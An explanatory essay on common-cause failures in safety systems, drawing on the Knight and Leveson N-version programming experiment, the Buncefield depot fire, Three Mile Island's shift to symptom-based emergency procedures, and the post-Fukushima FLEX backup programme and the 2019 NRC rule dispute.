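Physical parts often fail because they wear out, and two parts may wear out at different times. Software fails when a particular input exposes a mistake in the program, so two copies of the same program will fail on the same input. In 1978 researchers proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority result. The method assumes that different programmers make different mistakes.

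Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

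The individual programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. However, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Programs written by students at different universities also failed together, so bad habits learned at the same university may not fully explain the shared failures. Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works with exact numbers but not with the limited precision the program used. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot one of the two possible arrangements. The group's most experienced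 real-time systems programmer made several mistakes that others had also made.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. The same thing happens with hazard lists, so a hazard that nobody listed may also be one that nobody properly designed a safeguard for.

A second program still helped, though much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. According to the published counts, an average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, while an average pair failed together on about 13, so adding a second program made total failure about 54 times less likely. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together less than once. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the chance of total failure by a factor of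 more than thirty.

Knight and Leveson did not claim that N-version programming never works, and they warned that their result might not extend to other programs. The programs they tested were at most about 1,000 lines long and were written by students. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Whether the method works has become a more practical question again now that language models have made extra versions easy to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting with many versions of a program written from one specification. Versions from a single model could easily share mistakes, and the same worry applies to AI safeguards.

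### The fire at Buncefield

The Buncefield depot, which was the fifth largest fuel distribution site in the UK, had a float-operated cut-off very like the one at the invented depot. *Buncefield* (2011) is the official account of what went wrong, published by the COMAH Competent Authority, the two British regulators then responsible for major industrial hazards.

On the evening of Saturday 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow by pipeline into Tank 912. At 3.05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck, and the control room screen kept showing the same level while the tank filled. The gauge had three alarms, set at different levels, but all three relied on the stuck reading, so none sounded. An independent switch, set above the alarms, should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines and set off another alarm, but it did neither.

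By 5.37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. Drivers and passers-by noticed it and warned the staff, and at 6.01 somebody pressed the fire alarm button. This started the firefighting water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people, though nobody died. More than 20 tanks burned, some of them for days.

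The switch had failed because of a missing padlock. Staff could test the switch by raising a lever to imitate a full tank. The lever also had a lower position, because the manufacturer sold the same switch for detecting low levels. On a switch meant to detect high levels, lowering the lever disabled it. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the middle, but the manufacturer had not explained this to the contractor that installed the switch. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. After tests, they left the lever down or free to fall.

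The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor, but nobody found out why it kept sticking. The failures were not in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

The gauge and the switch were independent as devices, but they shared a contractor, who had installed one and maintained the other, and managers, who failed to keep track of either. An engineer comparing their designs might have estimated a small β, because they had different mechanisms and the switch did not use the gauge's reading. Nobody looked at the two together. The Competent Authority points out that trouble with the gauge made the staff depend more on the switch, and a disabled switch made them depend more on the gauge.

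Multiplying the small probabilities of a stuck gauge and a failed switch would have been badly misleading here, because the switch failed every time the lever was down. If the gauge then stuck while the tank was filling, the only remaining protection was a supervisor who might notice that the level had stopped changing, and the display for Tank 912 was behind several others on a single screen.

The barriers meant to contain the fuel failed too. The fire damaged the seals in the joints of the concrete walls around the tanks, and fuel and firefighting water leaked out through the joints and where pipes crossed the walls. Nobody could pump water away because the whole site had lost power. Fuel drained into a lagoon that was meant to supply water for the firefighters, which made it useless, and when the lagoon overflowed it flooded a pump house. The fire had disabled several of the safeguards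 against its own effects. The site's risk assessments had not considered a fire in more than one tank.

Buncefield is poor evidence about unanticipated failures in the strict sense, because everybody knew that a tank could overflow. The force of the explosion was a surprise, and the Competent Authority accepts that nobody could reasonably have predicted it. The case is much better evidence about the risk of depending on a shared mitigation. The switch would have stopped an overflow from any cause if it had worked, but it failed that night.

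### Diversity, testing and more layers

Engineers usually answer the objection about dependence by making the safeguards different from each other, testing them, or adding more layers in case the first ones fail. Each of these helps, but Buncefield shows how each can go wrong.

Diversity works by removing coupling factors. Two safeguards with different designs, power supplies and maintenance staff have fewer ways to fail together. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that having people work separately doesn't ensure that their work will differ. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for common ways of failing and change their designs to remove them. Software may need something equivalent. At Buncefield, the gauge and the switch had different mechanisms, but they would also have needed different people to look after them, or at least one person responsible for knowing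 the condition of both.

Testing can reveal a failed safeguard before anyone needs it, but it can also disable or weaken a safeguard. The original switches at Buncefield, from the early 1980s, could not be tested, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The newer switch had a lever for testing, and that lever disabled it. Nichols and Wildavsky give other examples from nuclear plants. The company building a second reactor at St. Lucie in Florida offered to start its emergency diesel generators whenever the power grid was under strain, to check that they worked. The regulator's staff decided against this because running the engines without a load could make them less reliable in an emergency. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators disabled several shutdown and emergency cooling systems to test a source of backup power, and had few ways to control the reactor when the accident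 began.

Testing also provides only limited evidence that two programs will almost never fail together, because the number of tests required is enormous. Knight and Leveson estimated that their million tests might represent about twenty years of use, but they would have needed a thousand times as many to expect even one joint failure at a rate of one in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the levels of reliability that life-critical systems require, and that other arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

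The third reply is to add layers, so that harm requires all of them to fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought this could make things worse. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) starts from the fact that every part of a system can fail, including its designs, operators and procedures, so people add backups, buffers and alarms. Occasionally, two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer or operator expected, defeating the safeguards and baffling the people in charge. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with little slack, the failures spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents normal because he thought highly complex systems would always be vulnerable to them.

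An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) explains that, in Perrow's view, adding backups makes normal accidents more likely because each backup is another part that can interact with the rest. At Buncefield, for example, the pump installed to fight fires probably started one. But most of what went wrong there was straightforward. The gauge had visibly stuck about once a week, and it last stuck two and a half hours before the overflow. Better maintenance would probably have prevented the accident, however complex the depot was.

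Nuclear plants provide clearer examples of problems caused by added safeguards. Nichols and Wildavsky describe snubbers, devices that damp the vibration of pipes in an earthquake. Snubbers can fail, they get in the way of inspections, and they make the piping stiffer, which puts more stress on it every time the reactor heats up or cools down. One inspector complained that four snubbers had become 4,000 or 5,000. Insulation that protects workers from hot pipes can hide cracks. Security checks that keep out intruders delayed experts needed during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

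Even so, an extra safeguard may still do more good than harm. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* makes this point about security at nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan had warned that hiring more guards might not improve security. Bunn agreed and added other ways it could backfire, such as making existing guards feel less valued. But he noted, as Sagan had acknowledged, that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still improve security considerably.

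Perrow's argument applies at least as much to listing risks one by one. A team that lists fifty hazards and gives each its own device has added fifty devices that can fail and interact. Nichols and Wildavsky criticized this habit of making each part of a plant as safe as possible without asking what happens to the whole. A single shared safeguard may replace many separate ones and leave the system simpler. But more depends on it, so the ways it can fail are worth listing. A failure mode and effects analysis of the Buncefield switch would have needed an entry for each position of the lever, including the lower position, which did nothing useful on a tank like 912. After the fire, the manufacturer added a pin that stopped the lever from moving to that position.

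## What changed when reactor emergency procedures were reorganised around symptoms?

Until 1979, operators at US nuclear plants had a separate emergency procedure for each type of accident, such as a loss of feedwater or a small coolant leak. These event-based procedures listed risks one by one, so they did not help with an accident that nobody had listed. Even with a listed accident, operators had to diagnose it before they could choose a procedure, and at Three Mile Island they got the diagnosis wrong. The industry then reorganised its procedures around the condition of the reactor instead of the cause of the accident.

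### The accident at Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island's second reactor was a pressurised water reactor. In this design, water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, to drive a turbine. High pressure stops the water in the core from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, part water and part steam, controls the pressure, and a relief valve on top of it opens if the pressure gets too high. No instrument at the plant directly measured how much water was around the core, so operators judged it from the water level in the pressuriser.

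The President's Commission on the Accident at TMI (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, reconstructed what happened on 28 March 1979:

- **4.00 am.** The feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds later the control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction, but the fuel went on producing heat through radioactive decay.
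- **13 seconds in.** The pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the power used to open it had gone off, and the operators assumed that it had shut.
- **2 minutes.** The pressure dropped sharply. Two emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 3,800 litres of water a minute. The level in the pressuriser kept rising.
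- **4 to 5 minutes.** One of the operators, Edward Frederick, shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 380 litres a minute.
- **5 to 6 minutes.** Water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressuriser, so the level there rose again. The operators responded by draining water from the system.
- **5.14 to 5.41 am.** The operators switched off the four main coolant pumps, which were shaking violently because they were pumping steam as well as water.
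- **6.22 am.** Somebody finally shut a backup valve and stopped the leak. By then the water had fallen below the top of the core.

The pressuriser level was misleading because the leak was at the top of the pressuriser. Water flowed towards the leak, and steam forming in the reactor pushed more water into the pressuriser, so the gauge rose as the system emptied. The operators had learned in training to stop the pressuriser from filling completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. They spent more than four hours trying to prevent this without realising that the core might be short of water.

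The operators did not restore full injection until nearly an hour after the leak stopped. The commission estimated that as much as two-thirds of the core had been uncovered and that parts of it had reached about 1,900 to 2,200°C. Inspections in the 1980s found that nearly half the core had melted.

The plant's procedures already covered a relief valve that was stuck open. One gave a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the drain pipe below the valve as a sign that the valve was open, and another required operators to close the backup valve at 130°F (54°C). The pipe reached 285°F (141°C). But the valves had leaked slightly for some time, so the operators were used to readings of around 200°F, and they attributed the rest to heat left over from when the valve had opened normally. They also faced about a hundred alarms within minutes, and had just found that closed valves were keeping emergency feedwater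 from the steam generators. The procedures included the right response, but the operators did not recognise which accident they were dealing with.

The emergency pumps started because the pressure had fallen, so they did not depend on a diagnosis. They were a shared mitigation because they would have replaced water lost through a stuck valve, a broken pipe or some other leak. After a couple of minutes, the operators misread the situation and turned them down. The commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the pumps running.

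Other investigators therefore blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the operators could have prevented the accident, but did not think this explained its fundamental causes. An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier had also been a warning. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an operator from that plant recalls that his crew turned off the same kind of pumps for the same reason, as their instructions required. A longer list of accidents would not have helped either crew much while the instructions for reading the pressuriser were wrong.

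### Watching functions instead of naming accidents

After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made US plants rewrite their emergency procedures. The new ones are symptom-based, meaning that operators choose their actions from what the instruments show and do not need to know what caused it. At the centre is a short list of critical safety functions, the things that have to keep working if radioactive material is to stay where it belongs. Plants designed by Westinghouse use six, in order of priority:

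1. Keep the chain reaction stopped.
2. Keep the core cool.
3. Keep a heat sink, which means somewhere for the heat to go, usually the steam generators.
4. Keep the reactor vessel and its piping intact.
5. Keep the containment building intact.
6. Keep the right amount of water in the cooling system.

Stopping the chain reaction comes first because the reaction produces far more heat than the emergency systems can remove. After the Three Mile Island reactor shut down, it still produced about 6 per cent as much heat as fission had been producing.

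Each function has a status tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a colour. Green means the function is satisfactory. Yellow means something is abnormal, and the crew decides whether to act on it. Orange means the function is under severe threat, and the crew deals with it after checking the remaining trees for red. If a tree ends in red, the crew immediately leaves its current procedure and starts the one for restoring that function.

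The tree for core cooling goes roughly like this:

1. Is the water or steam leaving the core below 1,200°F (about 650°C)? If not, the result is red.
2. Is the water safely below its boiling point at the present pressure? If so, the result is green and the crew moves on to the next function.
3. If it is not, is at least one main coolant pump running? If so, the crew checks an instrument that shows how much water is in the reactor vessel. Enough water gives yellow and too little gives orange.
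4. If no pump is running, is the temperature leaving the core below 700°F (about 370°C), and is the water in the vessel above a set height? Two yeses give yellow, one gives orange and none gives red.

None of these questions is about what has broken, so a crew facing a failure no engineer had considered would still try to get water into the core any way it could.

At Three Mile Island, a crew using this tree would have left the green branch within six minutes, when the water began to boil, no matter how high the pressuriser level was. But the result would probably have been yellow at first, because the coolant pumps were still running. A crew may decide not to act on yellow. The result would have turned orange or red only as the core lost more water and heated up.

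The tree also relies on readings that operators in 1979 did not have in a usable form. According to samsinn-wikis' *Operating experience*, an unsigned online guide to the modern procedures, plants added instruments after the accident to show how far the water was from boiling, how hot it was as it left the core and how much was in the vessel. Operators can respond to a dangerous state without knowing its cause only if they can measure that state, and the pressuriser level was a poor measure of it.

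### Why the accident-specific procedures stayed

The new system still uses lists. After an emergency shutdown, operators begin with one common procedure, in which they use the plant's symptoms to select a recovery procedure for a loss of coolant, a broken steam line or a burst steam generator tube. Meanwhile, someone monitors the safety functions and interrupts if one is failing.

The guide describes how a repeat of Three Mile Island would go. The operators would start in the common procedure, see that the water was too close to boiling and that pressure was rising in the containment building, and move to the procedure for a loss of coolant. There they would judge the water supply by the core temperature and how close the water was to boiling, so a high pressuriser level alone would not be a reason to cut back injection. In this account, the operators rely mainly on the accident-specific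 procedure, with the status trees as a backup.

Specific procedures are worth keeping because restoring a function is often a crude way to deal with a known problem. When a steam generator tube bursts, radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam system and can escape outside, even though the core may still be well cooled. Operators who know that a tube has burst can close off that steam generator early, without waiting for the core cooling tree to change colour, which may take a long time.

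Planners outside the control room had a similar problem. Lathrop (1981), in *Communication and Decision Aids for Nuclear Accident Management*, observes that emergency plans for the surrounding area had not anticipated a slow, confusing accident like this one, partly because planners had concentrated on accidents that develop quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's unusual answer, in draft guidelines from 1979, was that operators should call the authorities within fifteen minutes if they were confused about the state of the reactor. This covers any accident that confuses them. But Lathrop questions whether operators would be willing to call, and points out that the guidelines gave them no structured way to describe what they were unsure of.

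### Different accidents with the same symptoms

Symptoms can be ambiguous too. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* (1983), by the consultancy Wood-Leaver and Associates, acknowledges that procedures based on symptoms or functions could work well in theory. But it warns that quite different accidents may look alike to operators who concentrate on a few functions, leading them to make an ambiguous diagnosis and respond badly.

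The remedy was to test the procedures against possible accidents using what the consultants called operator action event trees. An event tree starts from a failure and branches wherever something could go right or wrong. If a valve leaks, for example, the emergency pumps either start or don't, and the operators either leave them on or turn them down. The analysts follow each path and check whether the procedure would lead operators to do the right thing.

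Engineers no longer organised the procedures around a list of accidents, but they still needed one to test whether the new procedures worked. Omissions from the list matter less when it is used for testing. If event-based procedures leave out an accident, operators have no written instructions for it. If reviewers leave the same accident out of their tests of symptom-based procedures, operators can still follow the procedures for maintaining the safety functions, though nobody has checked that they work in that case.

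An accident in 1993 at Palo Verde, Arizona, showed that the ambiguity was real. *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) describes how a steam generator tube burst and the crew worked through the diagnostic steps, one of which depended on radiation alarms. Twice they reached that step when the alarms were not active. Their training had encouraged them to follow the procedure strictly and not go back. The crew had realised that a tube had burst, and they eventually decided for themselves to switch to a procedure for restoring functions. It gave them a way to deal with the loss of coolant and another chance at the diagnosis, and they brought the plant to a safe state.

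### Crews in simulators

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied how much of that judgement crews still needed. They designed four emergencies that the procedures would not quite fit, and analysed 38 runs of them on training simulators at two US plants, with up to 11 crews at each plant.

In two of the emergencies, water leaked from the reactor's high-pressure cooling system into a low-pressure system used to cool the reactor after shutdown. A relief valve then sent some of the water to a tank inside the containment building, and the tank burst. The crew at first took this for an ordinary leak inside the building, the kind of ambiguity the consultants had warned about in 1983.

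One plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but crews could reach it only from a step in the ordinary loss-of-coolant procedure where they checked for radiation in a neighbouring building. The researchers timed the accident so that the radiation would appear after most crews had passed that step. Of the nine crews whose runs they analysed, eight could not reach the right procedure by following the rules. Six had passed the step before the radiation appeared, and the other two had moved to another procedure before reaching the step.

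All nine crews nevertheless noticed that something was wrong in the low-pressure system, most of them by asking what could be filling the tank that had burst. Five crews realised early that this was not an ordinary leak, because water was disappearing so fast that they expected more humidity and pressure in the containment building than they saw. One crew never discussed the burst tank and found the problem by chance, when somebody stopped a pump and its pressure did not fall.

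The other two emergencies combined a loss of feedwater with a relief valve that leaked while its indicator showed it closed, much as at Three Mile Island. The procedures covered the lost feedwater but not how to find the leak. Most crews found it anyway. Crews did less well at deciding whether to start emergency injection themselves. A note in the procedure allowed them to do so if conditions "degraded", but most crews did not realise they had the choice, and most let conditions worsen until they reached a more explicit instruction.

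In each emergency, at least one crew, or roughly 10 per cent, failed to identify the source of the problem. Roth and colleagues concluded that these crews still would not have lost the core. If they had kept following the procedures, they would eventually have reached steps that prevented serious damage, although the plant would have been in a considerably worse state by then.

This is fairly good evidence for procedures built around safety functions. They protected the core in accidents that their steps did not fit, even when the crew misunderstood what was happening. The evidence is weaker for failures nobody foresaw, since the researchers chose accidents they understood well enough to simulate. The success rate of about 90 per cent also comes from crews at two plants that volunteered for the study, so it may not apply to crews elsewhere.

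### How literally should operators follow a procedure?

People in the industry have drawn opposite lessons from results like these. Some think that a procedure should contain detailed guidance for every contingency. Frederick, the operator who cut back the pumps at Three Mile Island, later said that nobody should put an operator in a situation that an engineer had not already analysed. Roth and colleagues agree that some gaps are easy to fix. In one step of their simulations, the crew had to find and isolate a leak without instructions on how to do it. Somebody could have added those instructions. But in another case, the order in which the symptoms appeared kept eight crews from reaching a procedure that already existed. This problem was harder to fix, because the procedure's writers would have had to anticipate every possible order.

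Others accept that the procedures will inevitably have gaps but still want operators to follow them exactly. They think the procedures only have to prevent core damage, and that an operator who improvises might cause it. Westinghouse plants' procedures reflect this view. Massaiu reports that the plants' owners define diagnosis as finding the guidance that suits the plant's current state, which "does not require identification of the cause".

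Roth and colleagues favour giving operators more freedom to adapt procedures. They argue that no set of procedures can cover every accident in a system this complex, so operators must understand the plant and the purpose of each step well enough to adapt. They admit that their simulations do not settle the matter, and they rely partly on real accidents that involved several faults at once.

Massaiu compared strict and flexible crews in three later studies at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. In the first, 14 Swedish crews faced a burst tube without the usual radiation signals, as at Palo Verde. Nine went to the right recovery procedure without meeting the written condition for doing so. In the study's difficult scenarios, crews that departed from the written procedures mostly completed the essential tasks in time, while those that followed them exactly mostly did not.

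The second study used five American crews from three plants, where crews customarily followed procedures more strictly. In one scenario, the written steps could not stop a leak, and Massaiu recorded 13 things a crew might do or discuss beyond the procedure, such as sending someone to inspect the pipes. In another, the crews lost feedwater and had to cool the reactor by injecting water.

| Crew | Extra steps taken in the leak, out of 13 | Minutes spent cooling by injection | Cooled the reactor too far, endangering the vessel |
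|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 57 | No |
| 2 | 11 | 96 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 137 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 118 | Yes |
| 5 | 11 | 73 | No |

The two crews that added least to the procedure in the leak had the most trouble in the other accident. But five crews is a small sample, and the researchers had deliberately designed the scenarios to cause problems for anyone who followed the text literally. Massaiu also notes that less capable crews often fall back on following the steps mechanically when a situation overwhelms them, so some of these crews may have been strict because they were struggling. Plant rules do not fully explain the differences between crews either, because crew 3 came from the same plant as crews 1 and 2.

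A third study, with six Swedish crews, counted every deliberate action that the current step did not call for. About 60 per cent of these actions helped the plant. That record is decent only if the written procedure would have failed, which an operator may not know during an emergency. More skilled crews improvised no more often than the others, but they succeeded more often when they did. The bad decisions came mainly from a poor understanding of the engineering and of how the plant behaves in unusual accidents.

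This makes training at least as important as the wording of the procedures. Simulator sessions usually concentrate on the first hour or so after an accident begins, when the written guidance is most detailed. Crews seldom practise the later stages, when they need their own judgement more. After Three Mile Island, US plants added a shift technical advisor, an engineer who was supposed to give the crew an independent view, but Massaiu reports that these advisors often spend emergencies helping the crew comply with the procedures.

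The dispute now extends to accidents in which the core has already been damaged. Massaiu objects that the industry is writing guidelines for these accidents in the same style, with actions that depend on instrument readings, although the instruments may be unreliable or have failed by then. Without readings, a crew can't identify the symptoms it is supposed to respond to. At Fukushima in 2011, flooding cut off the power and operators lost most of their readings. US plants have since had to keep portable backup equipment that can restore some readings.

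## Can one set of backup equipment cover any natural disaster at a nuclear plant?

Operators who follow symptom-based procedures try to keep water in the core whatever has gone wrong, but they need pumps and electricity to do it. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in 2011, a tsunami left the operators of three reactors without enough of either. US plants have since bought portable pumps and generators that crews can connect after a natural disaster, so the plants don't have to predict which of their own systems will fail. But this equipment has to survive the disaster, so the plants went back to listing hazards in order to protect it.

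### How Fukushima lost power and cooling

Engineers design a nuclear plant to withstand a chosen set of events, which they call its design basis. The set might include an earthquake of a certain strength and a flood of a certain height. Anything worse is "beyond design basis", and the plant may or may not survive it.

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 11 March 2011 triggered the automatic shutdown of 11 reactors at four Japanese sites, according to *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), a rule notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Three of these reactors were at Fukushima Daiichi, where the other three were already off for maintenance.

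This account of events at the plant comes from *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response*, a fact sheet by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade body. The earthquake's shaking was close to what the designers had allowed for, and the key safety systems still worked. But the earthquake cut off grid power, so the plant's emergency diesel generators started, and for about 40 minutes all six reactors were safely shut down and cooled. Then a series of tsunami waves arrived, the highest about 14 metres, much higher than the one in the design analysis.

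The water disabled every emergency generator except one, which kept reactors 5 and 6 cool. The tsunami also wrecked the seawater pumps that carried the reactors' heat to the ocean. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 still had some equipment that ran on batteries or on the reactor's own steam, which worked for several hours and in some cases for more than a day. When it failed, the fuel in all three reactors overheated and melted. More than 100,000 people had to leave the area, according to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication.

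Having several generators was little help against a common-cause failure, since one flood reached nearly all of them.

Fukushima's designers had considered a tsunami but underestimated how large it could be, so the disaster was not an unanticipated failure in the strict sense. Lists of natural hazards may often fail in this way. There are a limited number of kinds of natural disaster, and a careful team can name most of them, but estimating the worst flood a site will ever see is much harder.

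### Starting from a plant without power

In July 2011 an NRC task force reported that US plants posed no imminent risk, but it recommended explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis. On 12 March 2012 the NRC ordered every US plant to develop the ability to cope indefinitely without its permanently installed sources of alternating current (AC), which powers most of its pumps.

Section 50.155 of the NRC's regulations, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* (eCFR), made this a general requirement when it took effect in September 2019. Plants must assume that a natural disaster has simultaneously cut off all AC power and normal access to the "ultimate heat sink", the river, lake or sea that takes away the plant's heat. They must still be able to cool the core and the used-fuel pools and protect the containment building.

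As with the rising fuel in the invented depot, the cause doesn't matter, whether it is an earthquake, a flood, an ice storm or something nobody has listed.

The industry had used the same idea after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. NEI explains that companies could not predict which equipment an airliner would destroy if it hit a plant, so they asked what they would need to cool the fuel without the installed safety systems. They bought portable pumps, generators and batteries and stored them away from the main buildings, for use wherever the aircraft struck. The 2019 rule keeps a separate requirement that plants have guidelines for fighting fires, limiting fuel damage and reducing the release of radioactivity after an explosion or fire has destroyed large areas of the site.

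The programme that the industry developed to meet the 2012 order is called FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". It has three phases, which three industry managers describe in Nuclear Engineering International:

1. The crew relies on installed equipment that needs no AC power, such as batteries, steam-driven pumps and protected water tanks.
2. The crew brings out portable generators and pumps from a store on the site and connects them to the plant.
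3. More equipment arrives from elsewhere and keeps the plant going until the crew can restore its normal systems.

For the third phase, the industry has centres in Phoenix, Arizona, and Memphis, Tennessee. NEI says delivery takes no more than 24 hours, with military aircraft available if the roads are blocked.

Each phase has to last until the next one is ready. Engineers therefore begin with a gap analysis to work out how long the plant could manage on its installed equipment. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the batteries last six hours and the crew needs eight hours to clear debris, tow a generator into place and connect it. That leaves a gap of two hours. If the crew can make the batteries last ten hours by switching off nonessential equipment, the plant has a margin of two hours instead. Other plants might gain time with better seals on the coolant pumps, which reduce leakage.

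The engineers also have to plan beyond the first day. A plant will eventually run out of clean water for its steam generators, and river water can clog them, so the engineers rank the available sources and calculate when the crew will need filters. They choose the smallest set of instruments that will let the crew monitor the reactor, because keeping too many switched on would drain the batteries. The 2019 rule also requires a reliable way to read the water level in each used-fuel pool from a distance.

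### Where the list of hazards comes back

The industry managers accept that it is "impossible to plan for all possible conditions" beyond the design basis. Yet the FLEX guidance, which NEI published in 2012, names five classes of natural hazard that every plant has to consider:

- earthquakes
- floods from outside the plant
- hurricanes, tornadoes and other high winds
- snow, ice and extreme cold
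- extreme heat

The list exists because the equipment has to survive the same disaster as the plant. A portable pump can supply water after any kind of disaster, unless the flood that disabled the plant also filled the shed where the pump was stored. Engineers go through the five classes for each site and assess how each would affect the storage building, the route from there to the reactor, and the points where the crew connects the hoses and cables. The crew must be able to reach at least one connection point entirely through buildings that can withstand an earthquake.

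They do the same for the first phase. The gap analysis counts only installed equipment that is protected against earthquakes, floods, wind and flying debris, or that engineers can show would survive them. At many plants, the tank that supplies the steam generators has no such protection. If a tornado threw a piece of metal through the tank, the crew would need the portable pumps much sooner.

The guidance also requires each site to have one set of equipment per reactor plus a spare, so a site with two reactors has three sets. Suppose each set has a 10 per cent chance of failing when the crew needs it, independently of the others. With only two sets, the chance that both reactors get a working one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The third set raises it to about 97 per cent.

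Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the disaster destroys the building where all three sets are stored. The chance of supplying both reactors falls to 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92 per cent. A fourth set in the same building would raise it to only about 95 per cent, while moving the three existing sets out of danger would bring it back to 97 per cent. These figures are invented, but common-cause failures typically follow this pattern.

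FLEX only partly covers disasters outside the five classes. The portable equipment can replace lost power whatever the cause, but its own protection is designed only for the listed hazards. A solar storm that shut down the grid for weeks would leave the equipment undamaged, so FLEX could work as intended. Volcanic ash could also cut off the power, but it could clog the portable generators' air filters, and a plant that had prepared only for the five classes might have no spares.

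Some disasters would also cause damage too quickly for the equipment to help. The plans assume that the first phase gives the crew some hours to work. But an earthquake strong enough to break one of the reactor's main pipes could drain the water much faster than anyone could connect a portable pump.

### Would the equipment work?

Workers at Fukushima had to improvise something like FLEX. They pumped water into the reactors with fire engines and connected car batteries to the instruments. A hydrogen explosion at reactor 1 damaged hoses and cables they had laid for the other reactors. This experience supports using portable equipment, since the workers had almost nothing else left, but it also shows how badly a damaged site can slow people down.

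US crews should be able to work faster. Their equipment is already on site, and NEI notes that it has standard connection points installed in advance. Plants also have written procedures for when to use it and how to return to the normal systems afterwards. But people have to move a portable pump, connect it and keep it fuelled, perhaps at night and after an earthquake, whereas installed safety systems often start automatically.

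The $4 billion that the industry has spent on all its post-Fukushima measures therefore does not show that they would work. The high-level switch at Buncefield was also in place on the night of the fire, but it did not work. Portable pumps may stand unused for decades, so plants will discover a flat battery or a missing hose only by checking the equipment, and an unrealistic timetable only by having crews practise. A dispute in 2019 was partly about whether the rule should require such practice.

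### The dispute over newly assessed floods and earthquakes

In 2012, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a loss of power and, on the same day, asked them to reassess their flood and earthquake hazards with current data and methods. Many of the original estimates were decades old. *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019), a statement by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, reports that roughly two-thirds of US plants turned out to face flood hazards beyond their original design. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the new estimate of flooding from intense local rain was more than 25 feet (7.6 metres) above the original design level. For earthquakes, the NRC asked 20 sites to study in more detail whether they could withstand stronger shaking.

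In December 2016 the NRC's staff sent the commissioners a draft final rule that would have required plants to protect their FLEX equipment against the reassessed hazards. The commissioners removed this requirement in January 2019 by three votes to two, along party lines. The final rule requires reasonable protection against natural events "equivalent in magnitude" to those in the plant's design basis. Plants must therefore have equipment for disasters worse than the design basis, but the rule does not require that equipment to survive them.

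Jeff Baran, one of the two commissioners who dissented, called the decision "a complete U-turn" in a letter to senators (NRC, 2019). He wrote that the commission had repeatedly and unanimously found that updated standards were necessary to protect the public adequately, and that nobody who commented on the proposed rule had questioned the need to protect the equipment from the real hazards at each site. He also objected that the rule let plants rely on old estimates even though climate change would alter the risk of floods, hurricanes and droughts. The other dissenter, Stephen Burns, thought the change would "significantly weaken" the most lasting reform to come out of Fukushima.

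The majority, chairman Kristine Svinicki and commissioners David Wright and Annie Caputo, based their case largely on a legal test for new requirements. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the NRC normally has to show that a change to an existing plant would substantially increase the overall protection of the public before imposing it. The majority found no basis for concluding that the extra requirements would do so. The NRC can skip this test if a measure is necessary for adequate protection, so the two sides disagreed about whether the test applied as well as about the value of the requirements.

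The majority also argued that the NRC could already deal with the new estimates by examining each plant's reassessment and ordering changes where needed, which might make more sense than one requirement for plants with very different sites. Baran agreed that the NRC had this power, but said nobody had meant it to replace the rule. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that the commission might never require upgrades at some plants whose hazards had turned out to be greater.

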